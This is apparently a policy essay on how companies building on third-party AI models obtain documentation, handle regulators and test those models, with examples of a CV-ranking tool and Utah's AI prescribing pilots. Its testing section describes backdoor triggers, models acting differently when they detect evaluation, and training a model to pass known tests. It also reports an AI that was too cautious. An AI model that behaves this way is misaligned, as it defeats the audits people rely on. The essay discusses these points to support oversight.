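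The developer has to provide some information without being asked. Schnurr distinguishes between a "push", when the supplier sends information on its own initiative, and a "pull", when the integrator asks for it. Pulling works for a question about CVs in two languages, since only the integrator knows that it receives them, but not for a fault that the developer discovered last week, which the integrator doesn't know to ask about. A good agreement would require the developer to report such faults to every customer that has declared a hiring use, which would also give customers a reason to declare it.

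Schnurr suggests that an integrator's request for information should relate to a specific duty under the Act, and that the integrator's claim is stronger the more the supplier's contribution affects the system's risks. The model produces the CV scores, so the integrator has a strong claim to information from the model's developer and almost none to information from the company that supplies the fonts.

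He also argues that suppliers should, at a minimum, share relevant information that the integrator cannot reasonably get itself. By that standard, the integrator has a weak claim to a general accuracy figure, because it can get a more relevant one by running its own CVs through the tool. It has a much stronger claim to know what the developer did about bias during training, which the standard form withholds and no number of test CVs would reveal.

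### Trade secrets and trusted third parties

Developers have good reasons to limit what they disclose. Answering thousands of questionnaires is expensive, an attacker could use a detailed list of weaknesses, and a competitor could copy a training method. Article 53(1)(b) therefore protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

Article 25 is less consistent. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows that its clause on trade secrets covers paragraphs 2 and 3 but not paragraph 4, which contains the duty to make a written agreement. The reference to paragraph 3 may be a drafting error, since that paragraph deals with product manufacturers and does not require anyone to share information. Read literally, the clause gives developers no express protection under the paragraph that applies to them most often. According to Schnurr, a recital fills the gap by stating that sharing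 information should not compromise intellectual property or trade secrets. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, so a developer could probably rely on it.

Schnurr would match the method of disclosure to how sensitive the information is. The developer could publish general facts on its website and share test results with the integrator under a confidentiality agreement. It could give the most sensitive material to a regulator or to a trusted third party that checks it and keeps it secret.

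A testing firm could fill this role for the CV tool. It would sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer, read the internal results on bias and tell the integrator whether those results supported using the model to rank applicants. The integrator would never see the training data, and the developer would not have to trust hundreds of small software firms to keep its secrets. The developer could also pay for one review and use it for every customer in recruitment.

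A simple pass would not help the integrator much, though. If scores fall when a CV mentions a career break, the integrator needs to know so it can change its prompt and test again. The third party should therefore be free to report the conditions under which the model fails, even if it cannot explain why. It should also be able to publish its fee and who paid it, since a firm that depends on developers for work has reason to be lenient with them.

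The law does not yet provide for a third-party check or for disclosure to a regulator instead of the integrator. Schnurr thinks the parties could arrange a third-party check by contract, because the integrator would still receive the result. He thinks disclosure to a regulator would need official guidance, because it would change whom the developer owes the information to. Such disclosure would also leave the integrator signing a conformity assessment based partly on evidence it had never seen.

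For hiring, the case for secrecy is often weak. A competitor who learned that a model gives lower scores to older applicants would learn almost nothing about how to build one, and any customer could discover the same thing by testing the model with enough invented CVs. Developers have a stronger case for keeping the details of their training data and methods secret. The Code's form does not distinguish well between these two kinds of information, because even a 200-word summary of measures against bias is withheld.

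### Complaining to the Commission

An integrator that cannot get its documentation has been able to complain since summer 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, implements Article 89(2) of the Act. The integrator emails a signed form, in any official EU language, explaining why it qualifies to complain and how it thinks the developer has broken the rules, preferably with evidence.

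The complaint channel covers only Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model developers. The integrator could complain that the developer never sent the Annex XII information or ignored a necessary question, but not that it refused a written agreement under Article 25(4). The retailer could not use the channel unless it had become a provider itself.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model developers. For a large firm, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million on a turnover of €20 billion. Hill (2025) explained in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement starts a year later for models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025. An integrator still using one of those models has little to threaten its developer with until August 2027.

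A fine would not necessarily get the integrator the information it wanted. The Commission can require the developer to comply, but the integrator may need the information before it releases the next version of its tool. Because the Commission handles complaints confidentially, other integrators with the same problem may not learn of a complaint until the Commission acts on it publicly.

Complaining also has drawbacks. The integrator must give its name, and PPC Land reports that the developer can get access to the file when exercising its rights of defence. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. The AI Office has a separate whistleblower tool that accepts anonymous reports from people professionally connected to a developer, so an employee who knew of a concealed test result could report it there instead.

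The named complaint is a serious commercial risk for a small software firm because its whole product may run on the model of the company it is accusing. The Commission's promise of confidential handling would not stop that company from declining to renew the contract.

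## Sector regulators that reach the model through the firms using it

Banks, hospitals and doctors need licences, and a regulator can set conditions on how they use AI. A banking supervisor usually cannot order a developer to explain how it tested a model, but it can tell a bank not to rely on the model without evidence that it works. The bank must then get the evidence from its supplier, produce it through its own tests, or stop using the model. If the bank does none of these, the supervisor can fine it or restrict its business, while the developer only risks losing a customer.

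A single bank may have little more influence over a developer's standard terms than the CV-ranking firm has. But if a supervisor asks every bank for the same evidence, a developer that refuses to provide it could lose the whole industry's business.

A supervisor's questions depend on its job. If a bank subscribed to the same CV tool as the retailer, the bank's supervisor would worry about the tool leaking applicants' data, or about an outage leaving the bank unable to recruit fraud investigators. If the tool marked down older applicants, that would mainly be a matter for discrimination law and, in the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties. The bank's job applicants therefore gain less from financial supervision than its depositors do.

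### US guidance on banks' models and suppliers

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on banks' models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

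The guidance recommends that independent experts challenge a model's design, and that the bank compare its predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it in use. The agencies recognise that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to validate the product and to understand its design, development data and performance. A bank that buys in a credit score can at least compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

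A footnote in the agencies' guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (AI that produces content or carries out tasks) because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have detailed guidance for statistical models, which they can often examine closely, but not for the language models they reach through an API. For those, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. Davis Polk reported that the agencies had promised to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative AI. The request was still planned as of 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

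An opinion article in American Banker complained that the agencies had left bankers to sort out the risks of AI themselves. The agencies had reason to be cautious, because no API customer could properly assess the design and development data of a leading language model. But a bank can compare a model's outputs with actual results and watch for deterioration without having the weights, so the agencies could have recommended those steps for generative AI straight away.

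The same agencies' June 2023 guidance on third-party relationships isn't binding either, but it has no such gap. It covers business arrangements between a bank and another company, whatever technology is involved. A bank should investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms, monitor the supplier's work and plan how to end the relationship. If the supplier won't provide some information, the bank should look for other evidence, add controls or consider a different supplier.

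Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, US regulators can also directly examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, as if the banks did the work themselves. Congress had tasks such as bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind. The Act might cover a model that keeps a bank's accounts, but it does not give regulators general authority over the model's developer.

### Critical suppliers in the EU and the UK

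Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to include certain terms in each one. If a service supports a critical function, the contract must let the firm and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving the supplier. A bank would probably need these audit terms for a model that detects fraud, but probably not for one that ranks CVs. The duty falls on the bank, so a developer that rejected the terms would lose the contract but would not break the law.

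DORA also allows direct oversight of suppliers on which many financial firms depend. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities chose the first of these suppliers on 18 November 2025, starting from the firms' registers, as described in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the authority for securities markets. The list has 19 companies, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

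Designated suppliers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The European authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per company, who would work with staff from national authorities. Other suppliers can volunteer for designation, so a developer that wanted to sell to banks could ask for oversight.

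The overseers can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but they can only recommend ways to fix a risk. Even under this direct oversight, the strongest sanction is applied through the supplier's customers. If a supplier rejects a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

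The UK government made its first designations under a similar regime in July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the three regulators that share the oversight, names companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These companies must follow rules on keeping their services running, and the law firm Linklaters (2026) expects the government to designate more over time. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all train AI models, but the designated companies supply cloud and other technology services. Neither regime's first list includes a company that mainly develops AI models.

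How a bank reaches a model therefore affects who supervises the service. If it uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, its supplier is AWS, which is under direct oversight in both the EU and the UK. If it calls Anthropic's API, it has to rely on its contract with Anthropic. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggests that the EU authorities could also look more closely at a designated supplier's own suppliers by examining its subcontracting. They might, for example, ask AWS how it checks the models it offers.

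Both regimes mainly address whether services stay available and secure. The UK criteria depend on whether a supplier's failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A supplier whose model answered every request on time but misjudged loan applicants would not obviously meet them. The case for designation would be stronger if most lenders used the same model, because one error could then affect lending across the country.

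### Medical products built on someone else's model

Medical device law also focuses on the company that sells the finished product. Suppose a firm builds an app that examines photographs of skin and suggests a treatment, using a general-purpose model it reaches through an API. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. Because the classification depends on intended use, the app is probably a device even if the model is not one and its developer makes no medical claims.

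US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly, so the skin app would not qualify. Its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and would have to show that the whole product works. The FDA's quality rules generally exempt companies that only make components and instead require the device maker to control its suppliers. The app's maker has to do this with whatever evidence the model's developer will give it.

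Changes to the model are harder to deal with. A device maker generally needs new FDA permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

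Such a plan suits a firm that retrains its own model every six months on new photographs. The app's maker doesn't know what the developer will change, or when. The maker could plan to move to the next version only if it classifies a fixed set of 2,000 photographs at least as accurately as the old one. However, the FDA expects a plan to describe specific changes that the maker can verify, so a plan to adopt whatever the developer releases next would probably be too vague. If the developer retires the old version and the new one fails the test, the maker may have to withdraw the app.

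The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise makes the manufacturer mainly responsible. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation authorised to assess products. The notified body can audit the manufacturer's suppliers where appropriate, sometimes unannounced, so in principle it could ask to visit the model's developer. If the developer refused, the notified body could withhold the certificate, which would punish the app's manufacturer.

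The manufacturer must also get the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The Regulation, as passed in 2017, has no general equivalent of the American change plan. The AI Act's allowance for planned changes will not cover medical devices until August 2028.

### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

Utah has set detailed conditions for a medical AI product without regulating the model itself. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company if the agency responsible for that rule agrees. The exemption lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice, by 12 months each time. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI under such an agreement to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire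 and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the AI may not prescribe any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. The app must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the treatments unsafe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways.

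Physicians check every prescription at first and fewer later.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of cases each month, and every case with a side effect | None stated |

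To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve the move in writing. ASCO AI in Oncology described the reviews differently, with one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third.

Nolla must report a serious injury, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription in advance. Otherwise it files monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports, and independent organisations check logs with patients' identities removed. Patients can consult a physician for free at any time.

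Every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, and the company must have insurance that covers errors by the AI or set aside its own money for claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its exemption at once.

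None of these conditions requires access to a model's weights. In its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for evidence that a product works and a plan to return it to an earlier stage if results worsen. It does not ask who supplies the underlying model. Nolla Health describes its technology as proprietary, but the office could impose much the same conditions on a company that used an API.

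The privacy terms would need more care in that case. Nolla may share patients' data with technical suppliers only if those suppliers act strictly on its behalf. A developer that kept prompts to look for misuse would arguably be acting partly for itself, so a company in Nolla's position might need the developer to retain no data.

The state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. An app that analyses face scans and recommends treatment to patients looks very much like such a device. The FDA declined to comment on an earlier Utah pilot and called the matter outside its remit, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

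### How Utah tightened an earlier pilot

In that earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's blog post *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has an AI working group that comments on new proposals before the state approves them.

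The state has also revised Doctronic's agreement. Originally, the AI could qualify to send renewals straight to pharmacists after 250 prescriptions in total, so renewals of blood pressure tablets could have counted towards autonomy for a medicine it had hardly handled. It now needs 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of approved drugs.

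The State of Utah reported in a presentation that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that the system was generally too cautious. The rate at which physicians agree with one another is a useful comparison for Nolla's 95% threshold. If two dermatologists agree on only 90% of acne cases, an AI that agrees with one of them 95% of the time may just be reproducing that physician's habits.

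### What these conditions achieve without the weights

Utah's short list limits the damage a wrong prescription can do, whatever the cause of the error. An unsuitable skin cream is usually less dangerous than an unsuitable heart drug. However, the list does not protect a patient whose more serious disease the AI mistakes for acne. Physicians can catch that mistake in the first stage if the photographs show it, but they may be less likely to notice it if they see the AI's diagnosis first. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the AI is accurate than a comparison with diagnoses they made without seeing its answer.

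The pilot's early results also apply only to the version of the product that produced them. If a company switched to a new model in the third stage, physicians would review as little as a tenth of the new model's prescriptions. The office's list of events that trigger a return to full review does not include a change of model. A regulator that allowed such products to run on an API should add it to the list, because the lighter checks would be based on the old model's results.

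An employer could apply part of the scheme to the CV tool. Recruiters might judge the first 500 applications without seeing the scores, then compare their choices with the tool's ranking. This would show whether the tool agreed with them, but not whether the applicants rejected by both would have done the job well. Acne treatment gives better feedback because physicians can see within a few months whether the patient's skin has improved.

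The objection to all these rules is that small firms pay for the checks while the developer stays beyond the regulator's reach. If Utah's two physicians each spend five minutes on every prescription, the first 100 take nearly 17 hours of physician time. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $2,500, about five times what 100 patients pay for a month at $4.99 each. A large company can absorb such costs more easily than a new one. Ten firms using the same model might also each pay to discover the same fault, and none could correct it.

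This is a good argument for making developers share what they know about their models, but not for exempting the firms that use them, since only a clinic knows which patients it accepts and what its physicians do with the advice. Regulators could reduce the duplication by publishing the faults that firms report, with the model's name and version, which would help other firms decide whether to build on the same model. Utah already publishes the terms of its agreements.

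## Testing and auditing a model without its weights

A supervisor can ask a bank for evidence about a model, and a retailer can ask the CV tool's integrator for test results. If the developer shares nothing, the integrator can still produce evidence by sending chosen inputs to the tool and judging the outputs, which engineers call black-box testing. This needs only ordinary API access and can cover the whole product as well as the model.

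The whole product needs testing because customers change a model's behaviour when they build on it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which models became less safe after being fine-tuned on harmless data, connected to a document search, or given a slightly different system prompt. They also describe a method for testing finished applications, which they tried at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

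### From a standard to a test

The tester begins by deciding what counts as a failure. Goh and colleagues start from general lists of AI risks and the relevant laws, keep the risks that matter for the product, and consult legal, technical and product staff. For example, wrong technical answers would worry a maker of aircraft parts more than hateful ones, and the reverse would be true for a virtual companion company. GovTech chose harmful or offensive content, unqualified legal, financial or medical advice, and political content, the last because the public service has to stay neutral.

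The tester then writes the test prompts. Each should resemble what users type and target a single kind of failure, so that a bad answer is easy to interpret. GovTech wrote some prompts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, because models trained mainly on Western text may miss local risks. Public test sets are a poor substitute, partly because the model may have been trained on them.

Testers run every case through the complete application, including its system prompt and filters. For a chatbot, a refusal often counts as the safe answer, and GovTech found that a second language model was best at spotting refusals. Goh and colleagues recommend checking any such automatic judge against human judgments. The safety score is the share of safe answers. Goh and colleagues set no general pass mark, and suggest that a team use its first results as a baseline, read the failures and decide which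 ones it can tolerate.

GovTech tested two chatbots that it was about to release to the public. It used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by inserting the basic prompts into attack templates. The chatbots responded quite differently because of their configuration and context, which supports testing each product separately. The development teams learned of risks early enough to deal with them before release. Goh and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot is evidence that a team can carry out the method but not that the chatbots were safe.

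The CV tool needs a different set of cases. GovTech's testers imitated people trying to make a chatbot misbehave, whereas most applicants simply send a CV and lose out if the tool scores it wrongly. The integrator could define a failure as a clear error at the cut-off, such as a score below 60 for someone who meets every requirement in the advertisement. It could draw 3,000 of the retailer's past applications at random, have recruiters mark the clear cases without seeing the scores, and then compare their judgments with the tool's scores. The recruiters would need 100 hours at two minutes per application, and the API fees would be $60 at two cents per CV.

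### How many cases are enough

Even if the tool makes no clear errors in those 3,000 tests, its true error rate could be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this rate a 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For 3,000 tests it is 0.1%, or 20 errors in the retailer's 20,000 applications a year. To reduce the bound to two errors a year, the integrator would need 30,000 clean tests, which is more than the number of applications the retailer receives in a year. A single error in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 32 errors a year.

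The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If GovTech's chatbots had answered all 33,600 harder prompts safely, the formula would give a bound of about one failure in 11,000. But the prompts included 21 versions of each question, and the chatbots may pass or fail all versions of a question together. If they always did, the prompts would count as only 1,600 independent tests, and the bound would be about one in 530. Neither bound would apply to ordinary use, because the testers wrote the prompts to provoke failures. A random sample of real applications avoids this problem if next year's applicants resemble last year's.

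Unfair treatment of a group is harder to detect because the tool shortlists some people and rejects others in every group. Suppose it shortlists 32% of men and 30% of women. If 10,000 women apply, a gap of two points costs 200 of them a place on the shortlist. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates. The factor 7.85 reflects two choices about error. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size when there is one (its power). With rates of 32% and 30%, the integrator needs about 8,400 CVs per group.

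An integrator that tests only 1,000 CVs per group can reliably detect only gaps of about six percentage points or more, so its finding of "no significant difference" should not reassure the retailer much. Running many comparisons can also produce false alarms. If the integrator compares twenty pairs of groups that the tool treats equally, it should expect about one.

The integrator needs far fewer cases if it runs each CV twice and changes only the name, because differences in experience between applicants no longer obscure the result. Suppose that replacing a woman's name with a man's lifts 4% of CVs above the cut-off and drops 2% below it. The net gap is again two points, but about 1,200 CVs are enough to detect it. A model can also give the same CV different scores on different runs, so the integrator should run some CVs twice unchanged to see how much of the change in scores is due to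 chance.

| What the integrator wants to know | Cases needed | Runs | API fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether clear errors stay at or below 20 in 20,000 | 3,000 CVs with no error | 3,000 | $60 |
| Whether shortlisting differs by two points between groups | 8,400 CVs per group | 16,800 | $336 |
| Whether the name alone makes a difference of two points | 1,200 CVs, each with two names | 2,400 | $48 |

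A name-swap test measures only the effect of the name. A tool unaffected by names might still mark applicants down for career breaks, which are more common among women. Comparing real groups of applicants would reveal the resulting gap, but differences in relevant experience could explain some of it. The integrator therefore needs both tests, and someone has to decide whether a career break should matter for the job. Because the API fees are low, a retailer should not accept cost as a reason for skipping the name-swap test. Comparing real groups is harder because the integrator must know which group each applicant belongs to.

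### Failures that arise between components

A product can fail even when each of its parts works as intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a company's mental health chatbot for staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The system adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database, and an outside service classifies the combination as a crisis. The model then writes a response suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress.

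Testing the model alone would miss this failure, because the response suits the information the model received. Testing the whole chatbot would reveal the exaggerated reaction but not its cause. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with a blended soup, in which a diner can taste that something is wrong but can't tell which ingredient is responsible.

The integrator can investigate further than an outsider because it controls several parts of the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes a company that deploys another firm's model as a "grey-box" investigator because it has logs, system prompts and records of tool use that outsiders lack. For example, the CV software might convert a two-column PDF to plain text and put one employer's dates next to another's job title. The model would read the scrambled text accurately and give a low score. If the integrator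 has stored the text it sent to the model, it can find the fault in minutes.

If the stored text looks normal, the integrator can rerun the case with one part changed at a time, for example without the filter or with a shorter prompt. It should also change several parts together, since some faults arise only from a combination of parts. If the bad score persists after every change, the cause is probably in the model or the host's service, and the integrator cannot trace it further.

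### What the outputs cannot establish

Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but cannot prove that none does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Such tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. For example, if a model gave full marks to any CV containing one odd phrase, a sample of 3,000 ordinary applications would probably not contain that phrase.

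A good result can also mislead. A developer that knows the test cases can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. This is one argument for keeping tests secret, as GSA proposes to do. Casper and colleagues add that a system can satisfy a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. The CV tool might treat the 1,200 tested pairs equally but penalise foreign names when the applicant also has a foreign degree, a combination the integrator had not thought to test.

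When a test reveals a fault, the model's outputs are of little help in fixing it. The model's own explanation of a low score is unreliable, and Casper and colleagues warn that training the model on the examples it failed may not remove the cause.

Google defended black-box testing in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, by claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more moderately that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. Such access gives auditors concrete evidence about the system itself, works regardless of the system's internal design, and lets them repeat a query as often as they like.

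These views conflict less than the titles suggest. Black-box testing is the best available way to find out how many qualified applicants the CV tool rejects, which nobody could work out by reading the weights. It is much weaker at finding rare failures and faults that someone has hidden.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That is doubtful if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this "evaluation awareness" as one reason why testing a finished model is not enough. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has also worked with OpenAI on research showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI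 Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo raised the same concern about the low deception rates testers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Apollo studies deception and attempts to escape control, so CV scores may be less affected. The two halves of a name-swap test also go to the model in separate requests, so it cannot compare them. But an invented CV with a generic employer and a tidy career could still look like a test. The integrator can reduce this risk by using real applications, keeping the normal system prompt and mixing the tests with everyday traffic.

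### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. They use "grey-box" for limited information from inside the model, not for the logs and prompts an integrator already has.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could add for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Error rates and name-swap tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise results from fewer runs |
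| White-box | Weights, internal activity and unrestricted fine-tuning | Evidence on whether the model infers an applicant's sex from a CV with no name |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, methods, documentation and internal test results | Biases the developer has already found, and their likely source |

An auditor who can see the probability of each possible answer needs fewer requests to test a model. If a model screening a CV is 62% likely to answer "shortlist" and 38% likely to answer "reject", the auditor learns this from one request. An ordinary customer, who sees only the answers, would have to send the same CV perhaps a hundred times to get a rough estimate.

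White-box access lets an auditor use a model's internal activity as evidence, as well as its outputs. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. Even after thousands of conversations without apparent pandering, the next one might contain some. But if a classifier cannot tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two differently.

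An auditor of the CV tool could look for traces of an applicant's sex in the same way after the software has removed the name. If the classifier found none, the model would probably not be using the applicant's sex. If it found some, the auditor would still have to check whether they affected the score, since a model can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and still under development.

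Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune a model to look for abilities that safety training has suppressed, since training on a few examples can sometimes restore them. This test matters more in audits of weapons and malware risks than in audits of hiring.

Outside-the-box information would probably be the most useful addition for auditing the CV tool. If an auditor learned that the people who rated the model's answers during training came from a narrow social group, they would know which biases to test for. With the developer's own test results, which are missing from the EU Code's standard form, the auditor could avoid repeating work and see what the developer had not tried.

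Developers worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use probabilities to work out details of a model's internal structure, and that an auditor who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to limit these risks. The auditor could practise on a mock model, then send an analysis to the developer's servers and get back only the result. Or the auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. In either case, confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules would apply, as they do in financial auditing.

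Auditors also need more than three weeks, because with less time they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but that outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code also requires "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a large jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information would suit a release that depends on the evaluation's result.

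### What outside testers could see in late 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access through an API. Developers took part voluntarily, evaluators depended on their goodwill, and each assessment covered a single point in time. By late 2026 a few organisations had much more access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, was getting "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions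 only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. An outsider with an API account could hardly have judged whether they had, because the question concerned how much AI was speeding up research inside the company.

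OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first on-site assessors in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more limited.

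*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. These tests look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined.

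Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Its right to explain these limits publicly is valuable because readers might otherwise mistake an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

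In September, more than 100 researchers and other specialists had set out what they expected from such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for each company to have several evaluating organisations, which should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. OpenAI meets the demand for several organisations, but its ban on publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

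These assessments mostly concern deception, loss of control and the automation of research, so an integrator cannot cite them as evidence that a model ranks CVs fairly. The on-site evaluators also cannot see how the retailer uses the scores. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. A developer could combine the two by having its on-site evaluators investigate failures that integrators report. If several hiring firms found the same bias in their outputs, the evaluators could look for the cause without giving the firms access to the weights.

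### What certificates and standards cover

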